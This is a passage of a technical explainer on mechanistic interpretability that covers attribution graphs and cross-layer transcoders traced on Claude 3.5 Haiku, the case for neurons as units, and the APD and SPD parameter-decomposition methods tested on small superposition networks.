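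But an averaged circuit can pass the usual tests without describing what the model does on any single prompt. Suppose a model uses one set of 20 connections on half the prompts and a completely different set of 20 on the rest. The averaged circuit contains all 40. It is sufficient on every prompt, and it passes a test of minimality because removing any connection changes the average score. Yet half of the circuit is irrelevant on each prompt, and the list of 40 connections doesn't show that there are two mechanisms.

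The neuron results of Li and Subramani suggest that something like this happens often, with prompts sharing a small core of neurons and differing in a much larger set. Averages are more informative for whole heads and layers, which recur from prompt to prompt, but we learn less about the task from those circuits. To find out which parts were necessary on a particular input, it is better to score that input by itself, and to average only over prompts whose separate circuits are similar. This requires building and comparing hundreds of circuits, but it can reveal two mechanisms where an average would show one.

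## Attribution graphs: tracing one answer through learned features

Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin". Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used an attribution graph to trace this answer and found that the model reaches it by two routes. It works out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalls the capital of Texas, and it also uses a memorised link between Dallas and Austin. An attribution graph traces the computation on one prompt, so it can't merge mechanisms from different prompts. A companion paper, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), describes the method.

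### Features in place of MLP layers

An attention head or MLP layer is too large a unit for this question, because it does many unrelated jobs on different texts. If we knew only that the twelfth MLP layer mattered, we still wouldn't know whether it supplied "Texas". Neurons are smaller, but many respond to several seemingly unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons.

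Researchers therefore train a second network to find better units, which they call features. The most common kind, a sparse autoencoder, rewrites the activations at one point in the model as a sum of a few features from a long list. People can often describe a feature in a word or two, such as "Texas", after reading the texts on which it is active. But Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda pointed out in 2024 that such a feature typically combines very many neurons, each with its own nonlinear function, which makes it hard to follow one feature's effect on another through an MLP layer. They used transcoders instead, which learn to produce an MLP layer's output from its input. A transcoder has many more units than the layer has neurons, but only a few are active at a time. These units are the features, and they replace the layer.

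Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one:

features at layer k: a_k = JumpReLU(E_k x_k)

imitated output of MLP layer n: D_1→n a_1 + D_2→n a_2 + … + D_n→n a_n

Here x_k is the residual stream at layer k, a_k is the list of feature activations, and the E's and D's are tables of learned weights. JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it is above a threshold and otherwise sets it to 0. Training minimises the squared difference between the imitated and real outputs, plus a penalty for active features. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, of which 235 are active on an average token. Its reconstruction error is 21.7%.

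A cross-layer transcoder shortens the graph because each feature can write to many layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a separate transcoder for each layer gave a seven-step path of Copenhagen features that passed along the same information. The cross-layer version collapsed them into features in the first layer. The shorter graph is much easier to read, but it misdescribes the original model if that model really does build up "Copenhagen" over many layers.

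### Scoring an edge

The features are not accurate enough to replace the MLP layers without correction. When Ameisen and colleagues tried this in an 18-layer research model, the model's most likely next token stayed the same on only half of the test prompts. They had chosen prompts where the model was right but less than 80% confident, so these were not the easiest cases. To study a particular prompt, they run the original model, subtract each MLP layer's imitated output from its real output, and add the difference back to the imitated output as a constant, which appears in the graph as an error node. They also fix every attention weight and normalisation factor at its value from the original run.

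The result, called the local replacement model, gives exactly the same logits as the original model on that prompt. The corrections guarantee this match, so it isn't evidence that the two models work the same way.

With attention and normalisation frozen, everything between one feature and the next is addition and multiplication by constants. The score of the edge from feature s to feature t is

edge = activation of s × effective weight from s to t

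The effective weight sums over every path from the output of s to the input of t, either directly along the residual stream or through attention heads that copy information between positions. It excludes paths through other features, because those have their own edges. One backward pass from t gives the effective weights from all earlier nodes, if it blocks the gradient at the original model's nonlinear steps.

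This is the same calculation as attribution patching with zero as the replacement value. It has no curvature error, because everything between the two features is now linear. In the local replacement model, the edges into a feature add up exactly to its input before the threshold applies. However, the score ignores any effect a feature has by changing what the frozen parts do.

### Adding up influence over every path

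Suppose a much simplified graph for the Dallas prompt has two tokens, one error node, a Texas feature, a "say Austin" feature and the logit of "Austin". The Texas feature has an activation of 4 and an effective weight of 0.625 on "say Austin", so that edge is 2.5. The other edges are as follows:

| Into | "Dallas" | "capital" | Error node | Texas | Say Austin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 6 | 0 | −2 | | |
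| Say Austin | 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 | |
| "Austin" logit | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

To rank the nodes, Ameisen and colleagues make every edge positive and divide each row by its total, so that the inputs to each node add up to 1. This gives the matrix A:

| Into | "Dallas" | "capital" | Error node | Texas | Say Austin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | | |
| Say Austin | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | |
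| "Austin" logit | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The strength of a path is the product of its edges. "Dallas" reaches the logit directly (0.2), through Texas (0.75 × 0.2 = 0.15), and through Texas and then "say Austin" (0.75 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.225). Its influence is the sum, 0.575. Multiplying A by itself gives the strengths of all the two-step paths, and multiplying again gives the three-step paths, so the influence of every node on every other is

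B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. If the graph includes several possible output tokens, the method averages each node's influence on them, weighted by their probabilities.

The last column below comes from removing each node from the simplified graph, where the logit starts at 5. The calculation assumes that the features' thresholds are low.

| Node | Influence on the logit | Running share of the total | Change in the logit from removal |
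|---|---|---|---|
| Say Austin | 0.600 | 28.6% | −3.0 (60%) |
| "Dallas" | 0.575 | 56.0% | −3.5 (70%) |
| Texas | 0.500 | 79.8% | −2.5 (50%) |
| "capital" | 0.240 | 91.2% | −1.2 (24%) |
| Error node | 0.185 | 100% | +0.95 (19%) |

For three of the nodes, influence equals the proportion of the logit that would be lost if the node were removed. Negative edges can make the two differ. Without the 6 from "Dallas", the error node's −2 switches the Texas feature off, so the proportion lost is larger than the influence of "Dallas". Removing the error node raises the logit, which the influence score can't show because it is unsigned.

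Influence therefore measures contribution, and a node can have high influence without being necessary. Two contributions that cancel each other out both stay in the graph. So do two parallel routes to the same answer, even if the original model could reach it by either route alone. Ameisen and colleagues consider this an advantage, because several mechanisms often work in parallel and a strict test of necessity could miss all of them.

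### Pruning

A raw graph can have millions of edges, even for a short prompt. Pruning ranks the nodes by influence and keeps the highest-ranked ones until their combined share of the total influence reaches a threshold. In the simplified graph, a threshold of 0.95 drops only the error node. The default, 0.8, also drops "capital", although the prompt would be unlikely to lead to a capital city without it. Pruning is less likely to remove something so central from a real graph, where many features share each role, but the example shows that a low-ranked node can still be necessary.

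The procedure then prunes the edges between the remaining nodes, keeping those that carry about 98% of the remaining influence. Together, the two steps typically leave a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. The paper acknowledges that the thresholds are arbitrary and were chosen by hand to get readable graphs.

They measure the loss with a completeness score, the share of the important nodes' inputs that come from something other than an error node. Pruned nodes count as errors. For a prompt that asks the 18-layer model to complete an acronym, the scores were:

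| Threshold | Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Reducing the graph from 236 nodes to 55 makes it far easier to read but lowers completeness by 17 points. Completeness gives partial credit for a node whose inputs are well explained, even if those inputs themselves depend largely on error nodes. The replacement score is stricter and counts only the influence that leads all the way back to the prompt. In the simplified graph, this is the influence of the two tokens, 0.575 + 0.240 = 0.815. On a real prompt that ends in "Examiner interviews are available via", the graph had a completeness of 0.80 before pruning but a replacement score of 0.61. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the scores were 0.78 and 0.37.

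### Checking the Dallas graph

Even a pruned graph has too many nodes to understand, so Lindsey and colleagues grouped features with related meanings by hand. One of their Texas features responds to text about Texas law and government, but only its connection to Texas matters on this prompt. In the grouped graph, "Dallas" features feed Texas features, "capital" features feed a "say a capital" group, and the Texas and "say a capital" groups both feed "say Austin". Direct edges also connect Dallas features to Austin features, which is the memorised shortcut.

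The graph describes the substitute model, so the researchers tested it on Haiku itself by pushing each group's activations below zero and measuring how the other groups changed. Inhibiting the Dallas group weakened the Texas group but left the "say a capital" group almost unchanged, and Haiku named other state capitals. Inhibiting the "say a capital" group made Haiku give an answer that wasn't a capital.

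In the most persuasive test, they ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas", found the features for California, and activated them in the Dallas run while inhibiting the Texas features. Haiku answered "Sacramento". If the answer had come only from the shortcut, swapping these features shouldn't have produced California's capital. Swaps with places that aren't US states sometimes required activating the inserted features more strongly.

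Part of this agreement is automatic. The researchers apply each intervention over a range of layers and hold the MLP outputs in that range fixed, so a feature's direct effect on another feature within the range has to match the graph. They also freeze the attention patterns. Only the knock-on effects and the final answer test the graph, and Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to the answer.

Setting features to zero often doesn't change the answer much, so the researchers set them to negative values instead. They suspect that a group of features captures only part of the mechanism, so the rest still works when the group is removed. The tests therefore show that changing the Texas features can change the answer, but not that these particular features are necessary for Haiku to answer "Austin".

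Some checks only partly match the graph. Haiku adds 36 and 59 using separate groups of features for the last digit and the rough size of the sum. Inhibiting the features for a last digit of 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 to itself and kept the same tens digit. By the same logic, inhibiting the features for 9 should give 92, but Haiku answered 91.

For a more systematic check, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts, one at a time. The rank correlation between one feature's influence on another and the actual effect of ablating the first was 0.72. Influence also predicted the effect on the output better than the direct edge to the logit did, so adding up the longer paths is worthwhile. These are good results for a score that needs no interventions, but the test covered only features already in the graph, so it doesn't measure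 how much the graph left out.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter. Anthropic has released an open-source library for the method. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath introduce replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind.

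### What the graph leaves out

The largest omission in attribution graphs is why an attention head attends to one word rather than another. An edge can show that a head copied information between two words, but the score treats the attention pattern as fixed. For example, Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph attributes this to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show how the model found that word. A head probably attended to the word that followed the earlier "Aunt".

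The graph for a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War fails in the same way. It traces the answer "B" back to the letter B in the list of options, but does not show how the model knew that 1945 was correct.

One possible fix is to find features for attention as well. In *Tracing Feature Circuits*, nuppal (2026) trains transcoders on GPT-2 to reproduce each head's queries and keys, with about 10 to 20 features active per token. An attention score then breaks down into contributions from pairs of features, one from the current token and one from the earlier token. The difficulty is that the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features.

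Error nodes also leave gaps in the graph. They have no inputs and no readable meaning, so any path traced back to one stops there. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malware written in scrambled capitals, it refused, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph didn't show what had triggered the refusal.

The graph also leaves out inactive features, though an answer can depend on a feature being off. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are on by default when someone asks it a question, and features for familiar names switch them off. To explain why Haiku answers a question about Michael Jordan, we have to know that the "can't answer" features would have been active if the name were unfamiliar. The researchers found these features by comparing the prompt with one about an invented "Michael Batkin", so they still needed the paired prompts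 that attribution graphs were supposed to make unnecessary.

Finally, the substitute may produce the right activations through different computations from the original model's. To test this, Ameisen and colleagues made the same change inside the local replacement model and the original, then compared the effects on later activations. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean identical directions), but the differences grew considerably over further layers. The largest transcoders did slightly worse than smaller ones, so adding features doesn't seem to solve the problem. The paper uses "mechanistic faithfulness" to mean that the two models respond alike to such changes. Bushnaq and colleagues use the same term for a stricter requirement that covers every combination of ablations.

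### Going back to neurons

Scoring the model's own neurons would avoid training a substitute for the MLP layers and adding the error nodes that come with it. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that this training takes about 3,800 hours on one H100 chip for a model with 9 billion weights. In 2025, they compared features with neurons, after setting all weak neuron activations to zero, and the features did better on every measure. Several groups have since argued that researchers gave up on neurons too early.

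Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons give circuits as sparse as those made from sparse autoencoder features. They scored neuron activations with RelP, the altered backward pass that did much better than attribution patching on MLP layers. Their result suggests that some of the apparent advantage of features over neurons came from poor scores for neurons. It is consistent with the 2025 comparison, which used cross-layer transcoders and a different score.

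The main objection to using neurons as units of analysis was that they respond to unrelated things. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neuron "poles" in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job. A neuron can be active in a positive or a negative direction, and each direction is a pole. About 7% more have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. On this view, many neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things began with one idea and expanded to others connected to it. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

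Cammarata offers this as a working hypothesis, and the 90% figure depends on how many weak activations are counted and what qualifies as one job. Someone who decides whether jobs are related after seeing them can also be too generous. Tests of prediction are more convincing. In a companion paper by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, AI agents wrote descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model, and a second model used these descriptions to distinguish text that activates a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The paper also sorts each neuron's activity by what causes it and how later parts of the network use it, and most neurons have one dominant role.

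*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), Anthropic's own reassessment, published in November 2026, looks at what a neuron adds to the residual stream instead of what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the Gospel of John, and it adds "John" each time. An automated description of the neuron, based on when it activates, doesn't mention John.

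In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A neuron with several meanings does little harm to the scores for one input if it has only one of those meanings on that input. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons mostly represent related concepts. An individual neuron's ablation score would therefore often be small even when the group is indispensable.

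### How the unit changes the size of a circuit

A circuit made of neurons can still be very large. Tigges and colleagues zeroed the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in their model's experts (blocks of neurons that the model switches on for some tokens and not others), and the loss rose by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 models have to keep on each token to limit the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

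An average token in Haiku has 235 active features, far below the neuron count, but the two counts meet different standards of accuracy. The neurons keep the model's loss within 2.9% of its original value, while the features leave a fifth of the MLP outputs unexplained, which the error nodes supply. Both counts also cover everything the model does at a token, and the circuit for one answer can be much smaller, as in the 55-node acronym graph.

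A feature is also a larger unit than a neuron. A neuron adds one fixed direction to the residual stream, in its own layer, while a cross-layer feature in the first layer of the 18-layer model's transcoder can write a different direction to each of 17 layers. Replacing seven Copenhagen features with one therefore shortens the circuit partly by making each unit larger.

The number of features also depends on the size of the transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues found that larger transcoders had more specialised features. They also wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Someone looking for the part that makes Haiku say "during" would get a different list of features on each prompt, even if the model does the same thing every time. Researchers can group related features by hand, but then the size of the circuit depends on who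 does the grouping. They can also split the model's weights into pieces that add up to the original weights. This needs neither a substitute for the MLP layers nor error nodes, but researchers still have to choose how finely to split the weights.

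## Scoring pieces of the weights in small models whose mechanisms are known

A network uses its weights to compute its activations. A "Texas" feature in the activations shows that the network has information about Texas at some point, but not which weights put it there. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) proposed splitting up the weights instead. They treat all of a network's weights as one long list of numbers and look for other lists of the same length, called parameter components, that add up to it. Each component can be zero almost everywhere.

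For example, a network that has memorised that the sky is blue may store this fact across many neurons in several layers, so no single neuron, head or layer corresponds to it. A parameter component can include weights from anywhere in the network, so one component could hold the whole fact. Removing that component should change the output on inputs where the network uses the fact and have no effect on other inputs.

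Splitting the weights should also limit the number of parts. Parameter components must add up to the original weights, so adding one means changing others, whereas a transcoder can always be given more specialised features, even for a layer that does the same simple thing to every input. Removing a component subtracts its weights, so researchers don't have to choose a replacement activation.

Nobody knows the true mechanisms of a language model, so we couldn't check whether a method had found them. Braun and colleagues therefore began with networks small enough that their mechanisms were known, or at least expected.

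### Two test networks

The first network comes from earlier research on superposition. It receives five numbers, squeezes them into two and tries to recover the original five:

output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here x is the list of five input features, each of which is zero 95% of the time. W is a table of weights with two rows and five columns, Wᵀ is the same table with its rows and columns swapped, and b is a list of constants. Each feature has its own column of W, and training places the five columns at the corners of a pentagon.

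Suppose every column has a length of 1.2 and every constant is −0.45. If the first feature is 1 and the others are 0, the network computes 1.44 for the first feature, 0.44 for its two neighbours and −1.16 for the other two. Adding the constants and applying ReLU leaves 0.99 for the first feature and 0 for the rest. Deleting every column of W except the first changes the five numbers to 1.44, 0, 0, 0 and 0, but the final output is the same. Only the first column is necessary on this input, so a good method should find five components, one per column. Standard ways of splitting a matrix, such as singular value decomposition, can't do this because they divide a matrix with two rows into at most two pieces. A larger version of the model has 40 features in 10 dimensions.

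The second network has 100 inputs, each of which is zero 99% of the time and otherwise lies between −1 and 1. It is trained to output x + ReLU(x) for each input x. A fixed random matrix maps the inputs into a residual stream of 1,000 numbers, which carries x straight to the output. An MLP layer with only 50 neurons has to compute ReLU(x).

The network could use one neuron for each of 50 functions and ignore the other 50. Training finds a better solution in which each function uses several neurons and each neuron serves several functions. This solution is only approximate, so an input of 1 gives an output of about 1.6 instead of 2. Researchers know which functions this network learned, but they had to work out how the computation is divided among its weights, and two methods later gave different answers.

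### Scoring components with gradients

Braun and colleagues called their method Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD). It starts with a set of random components and repeatedly adjusts them. At each step, it scores every component on every input in a batch:

A_c(x) = √[ (1/d) × Σ_o ( Σ_i gradient of output o with respect to weight i × P_c,i )² ]

P_c,i is the amount that component c contributes to weight i, and d is the number of outputs. The inner sum is attribution patching applied to weights, and it estimates how much output o would change without the component. The score is the root mean square of these estimates over the outputs.

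For example, a network with two weights and two outputs might have gradients of 2 and 0 for the first output and 0 and 1 for the second. A component that contributes 0.3 to the first weight and 0.8 to the second then has estimated effects of 0.6 and 0.8 on the two outputs. Its score is √((0.36 + 0.64) / 2), or about 0.71.

The calculation needs a separate backward pass for every output. That is manageable with 100 outputs, but a language model usually has tens of thousands.

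APD next keeps the components with the highest scores, adds them together and runs the network with only those weights. The number to keep, k, is an average over the batch. With k = 1.28 and 2,048 inputs, APD keeps the 2,621 highest scores, so some inputs get more components than others. Three losses then determine how the components change:

- The first is the squared difference between the original weights and the sum of all the components.
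- The second is the difference between the original output and the output from the selected components alone.
- The third penalises complicated components. It adds up the singular values of each selected component's matrices, usually raised to a power slightly below 1. A matrix's singular values measure how strongly it acts in each of its independent directions, and the number that aren't zero is its rank, so this penalty favours components of low rank.

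The last two losses are meant to make the description of what the network does on each input as short as possible. Suppose there are 1,024 components, so naming one takes 10 bits, and recording the activity of each rank-one piece takes another α bits. Listing two rank-one pieces separately takes 20 + 2α bits. Merging them into one component of rank two reduces this to 10 + 2α, but wastes α bits whenever the network uses only one of them. Merging is therefore worthwhile when the network nearly always uses the pieces together.

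In the five-feature network, APD found a component for each column of W. The components pointed in almost exactly the right directions but were about 11% too short. In the 40-feature network they were about 6% too short. Braun and colleagues suspect the penalty on singular values caused the shrinkage, since it penalizes large weights as well as high rank.

In the 100-function network, APD started with 130 components and found one for each function. Braun and colleagues tested the components by removing random halves of them. The output hardly changed when they kept the component for the active function, but the error was much larger when they removed it. Some components also helped compute a second function, so removing them caused errors on inputs where they were supposed to be unimportant.

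### Trouble with the fixed k and the gradients

An input to the 100-function network activates one function on average, which suggests k = 1. But the total number of active functions in a batch of 256 inputs is typically about 16 above or below 256, so k = 1 provides too few components in nearly half of all batches. APD then does better by packing two functions into one component. With k = 1.28, APD can use 327 components per batch, which is almost always too many, and it spreads some functions over several components. Braun and colleagues saw both problems when they tried these values.

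Knowing how often each feature is active isn't enough to choose k either. In the 40-feature network, the average input has two active features, yet the published run used k = 1. APD's results were very sensitive to k, and no one would know the right value for a language model in advance. On a hand-coded network that computes four trigonometric functions, small changes to other settings also led to very different components, and Braun and colleagues describe the result they show as cherry-picked from many runs.

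Gradient scores can badly underestimate a component's effect, for instance when attention is saturated. Such errors are more harmful in APD than in attribution patching, where a wrong score gives the wrong ranking but doesn't change the network. APD uses the scores to choose which components to train. If the component that produces the output gets a low score, APD leaves it out and trains other components to reproduce the output. The omitted component gets no correction from the output loss, whose gradient passes only through the selected components.

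Finally, each parameter component needs as much memory as the whole network, so splitting a model with 67 million weights into 10,000 components would require storing 670 billion numbers.

Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, split up gradients instead of weights. They pair each input with another chosen at random, measure how far apart the two outputs are, and calculate the gradient of that distance with respect to every weight. Their method then learns a set of low-rank directions in the space of weights, a few of which should be enough to rebuild any of these gradients. A direction's score on an input is the average size of its contribution to the gradient over many partners. In the five-feature network, the method found one direction for each feature and rebuilt the gradients with 19% error, which Chrisman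 and colleagues attribute to interference when several features are active. The directions show which small changes to the weights would affect the output on an input, but they don't add up to the original weights. Someone also has to choose the fixed share of highest scores that the method keeps.

### Learning how much of each piece can go

Bushnaq and colleagues designed Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD) to avoid the fixed k, the gradient scores and the huge components. It splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces called subcomponents:

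W ≈ U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + U₃V₃ᵀ + …

Each subcomponent has a direction V that it reads from and a direction U that it writes to. If V is (1, 0, 2) and the incoming activation is (3, 5, 0.5), the subcomponent reads 3 + 0 + 1 = 4. If U is (0.5, −1), it writes (2, −4). In the 100-function network, the matrix that feeds the neurons has 50,000 weights, but each of its subcomponents takes only 1,050 numbers to specify. A matrix can have more subcomponents than it has rows or columns, so five subcomponents can fit in two dimensions. A parameter component is a group of subcomponents that are important on the same inputs.

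On each input, every subcomponent gets a causal importance, g, between 0 and 1. It measures how far the subcomponent resists ablation on that input. During training, SPD multiplies the subcomponent by a mask:

m = g + (1 − g) × r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each subcomponent and each input. The mask is never lower than g, so g is the fraction of the subcomponent that has to stay.

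| Causal importance | Mask if r = 0 | Mask if r = 0.5 | Mask if r = 1 | Ablation allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | Any amount |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 | Up to 80% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | None |

These scores are correct if the masked network gives nearly the same output as the original for every choice of the random numbers. There are infinitely many choices, so SPD can't check them all and instead tries new random ones at each training step. A very small neural network for each subcomponent predicts g from the number that the subcomponent reads, which is 4 in the example above. SPD trains these predictors together with the subcomponents. After training, scoring a new input takes no ablations, but the score is a prediction and can be wrong.

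The training loss has four parts:

loss = weight error + β₁ × output error with all matrices masked + β₂ × output error with one matrix masked at a time + β₃ × Σ gᵖ

The weight error keeps the sum of the subcomponents close to the original weights. The two output errors compare the masked network's output with the original's. Masking everything at once gives noisy results, so the third part masks one matrix at a time and averages the errors. With these three parts alone, SPD could set every g to 1, which would prevent any ablation and so avoid output error. The last part penalises this by adding up the importance scores, each raised to a power p. A subcomponent should then keep a high g only if masking it would increase the output error enough.

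The penalty applies to importance, not to the size of the weights, so a necessary subcomponent doesn't have to shrink. Splitting it in two doesn't reduce the penalty, because the network needs both halves and each gets a score of 1.

### Importance and redundancy

In the redundant sum min(1, a + b), importances of 1 for a and 0 for b pass every masking test, and so do importances of 0.5 for each. The penalty decides between them:

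| Power p | Penalty for scores of 1 and 0 | Penalty for scores of 0.5 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.41 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 |

A power below 1 assigns the importance to one of the two terms, and a power of 2 divides it equally between them. Bushnaq and colleagues used a power of 1 for the five-feature network and 2 for the 100-function network. They expected many powers to give similar results on the superposition networks, where the mechanisms aren't redundant. In a network with backup mechanisms, the choice of power could change which parts count as important.

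They also point out that a subcomponent can be causally important even though the output doesn't depend on it in Lewis's sense. An importance of 1 for subcomponent *a* means only that *a* has to be kept if *b* might be missing.

### Why the ablations are random and partial

Components that have nothing to do with a network's mechanisms can still pass the test of deleting everything unimportant at once. Suppose a network multiplies every input by 2, using a single weight. Someone splits this weight into components of 2, 2 and −2, which add up to 2, and claims that the first handles small inputs, the second handles large inputs and the third is never important.

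Deleting the two unimportant components leaves a weight of 2 on every input, so the claim passes. Under partial ablation, the weight on a small input is 2 + 2 × (mask on the second) − 2 × (mask on the third):

| Mask on the second component | Mask on the third component | Weight on a small input |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 3.4 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The error doesn't appear when all the masks are equal, as with c and d in the sum 5 + c − d. It almost always appears when each component has a separate random mask, and is typically about 0.8. SPD could remove it only by giving all three components an importance of 1 on every input. That would carry three times the penalty of a single component of 2, so training favours the correct answer.

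Braun and colleagues had already described a larger version of this trick, in which the components are unrelated networks, each an expert at one task, plus a final component that makes the weights add up correctly. They therefore required inactive components to meet the standard later called mechanistic faithfulness. Checking every combination of ablations during training was impractical, so APD relied on gradients instead. SPD tests the requirement directly, but only on a sample of the possible combinations.

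There are about a million ways to choose which of 20 unimportant subcomponents to delete, not counting partial ablations. Deleting all 20 tests only one of these combinations. Random masks test many more over the course of training but can still miss a rare, damaging one, so the next version of the method added adversarial ablation.

### How close the pieces are to the true ones

To grade both methods on the superposition networks, researchers match each column of W with the component or subcomponent that has the highest cosine similarity to it. The size ratio is the length of the learned column divided by the length of the original.

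| Network | APD cosine | APD size ratio | SPD cosine | SPD size ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 0.935 | 1.000 | 1.010 |

SPD's directions are correct to three decimal places and its sizes are within about 1%, so almost no shrinkage remains. It also needed less tuning. These measures use only the best match for each column, so they wouldn't detect extra pieces. But Bushnaq and colleagues gave SPD 20 subcomponents for the five-feature network, and the 15 extra ones ended up with almost no weight.

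They then made the task harder by inserting an identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged, in the middle of the network. The network uses this matrix on nearly every input. In the five-feature version the matrix has rank two, so building it takes two rank-one pieces, but a transcoder could describe it with any number of specialised features. SPD found exactly two subcomponents for the matrix and five for the columns of W, while APD failed on this network. This is better evidence against needless splitting than the first test, because the mechanism to be recovered here isn't specialised.

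### One hundred output mechanisms or one

In the MLP layer of the 100-function network, the input weight matrix carries information from the residual stream to the 50 neurons, and the output weight matrix carries the results back. APD and SPD both found 100 mechanisms in the input matrix, one for each function, but SPD had only 100 subcomponents available for each matrix, so it couldn't have found more. SPD's subcomponents closely matched the original weights, neuron by neuron.

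APD and SPD decompose the output matrix differently. APD splits it into 100 parts that roughly correspond to the functions. SPD uses only 50 of its 100 subcomponents, and many of them are important whichever function is active. Bushnaq and colleagues interpret these 50 as a single component of rank 50, which adds the neurons' outputs back to the stream in the same way for every function. Before running SPD, they had thought either result was possible.

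The difference between the two matrices makes sense geometrically. The input matrix reads from a stream of 1,000 numbers, where 100 random directions hardly overlap. When one function is active, the subcomponents for the other 99 read almost nothing, so masking them does little. The output matrix reads from only 50 neurons, so some of the 100 patterns of neuron activity must overlap. A subcomponent for one function would also respond to others, and masking it would disturb their outputs.

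Bushnaq and colleagues blame APD's answer on a poor choice of k, and a rough calculation supports this explanation. About 63% of inputs have at least one active function and would need the shared output component. The average input also needs one component for the input matrix, for a total of about 1.63 components per input. APD used k = 1.28, which was too small to allow this solution.

SPD also avoids the components that partly computed a second function, and its pieces are closer to the original weights. These are good reasons to prefer its answer. However, no one built this network by hand, so there is no independent record of its mechanisms. The case for a single output mechanism depends on accepting SPD's standard, under which two pieces are separate only if the network can use one without the other.

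### Setting the penalty

SPD replaces k with another setting, the weight β₃ on the importance penalty. Its effect is easiest to see with a single subcomponent that adds c to a single output. Suppose p = 1 and the output error is squared. A mask of m leaves the output short by c(1 − m), and averaging the squared error over the random numbers gives c²(1 − g)²/3. Training therefore minimises

c²(1 − g)²/3 + β₃g

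which is lowest at g = 1 − 1.5β₃/c², or at 0 if that number is negative.

| Contribution c | Importance if β₃ = 0.01 | Importance if β₃ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.985 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| 0.2 | 0.625 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

An importance of 0 therefore means that ablating the subcomponent does less damage than the penalty for keeping it. A stronger penalty removes more of the small contributions but also lowers the scores of clearly necessary subcomponents. Training then masks those subcomponents too, which raises the output error.

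Bushnaq and colleagues tried several penalty strengths on the 100-function network. When the penalty was too weak, many subcomponents of the input matrix had high importance scores when a single function was active. In principle any penalty above zero should prevent this, but only if training has no noise and the unused mechanisms have no effect on the output. When the penalty was too strong, scores that should have been 1 fell well below it and the output error rose. The output matrix also split into about 100 subcomponents instead of 50, roughly one per function.

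They recommend checking that at least some subcomponents have an importance of 1 on most inputs, because the penalty is probably too strong if none do. Another check is to insert a known mechanism, such as an identity matrix, and see whether SPD recovers it. In their experience, a much wider range of values worked for β₃ than for k.

### The effect of negative masks

The splitting under a strong penalty turned out to have another cause. The predictor for each subcomponent can produce any number, so SPD has to convert it to an importance between 0 and 1. The obvious conversion changes everything below 0 to 0 and everything above 1 to 1, but it gives a predictor whose output is −5 a gradient of zero, since a small change in the output still gives an importance of 0. If the subcomponent later became necessary, training could not raise its score.

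Bushnaq and colleagues avoided this in the 2025 version by multiplying negative outputs by 0.01 instead of changing them to 0. An output of −5 then gave an importance of −0.05, and the mask could be anywhere between −0.05 and 1. A negative mask replaces the subcomponent with a small, reversed copy of it. They reasoned that this should usually be harmless, because if a subcomponent doesn't affect the output, its mask can be slightly negative as easily as zero.

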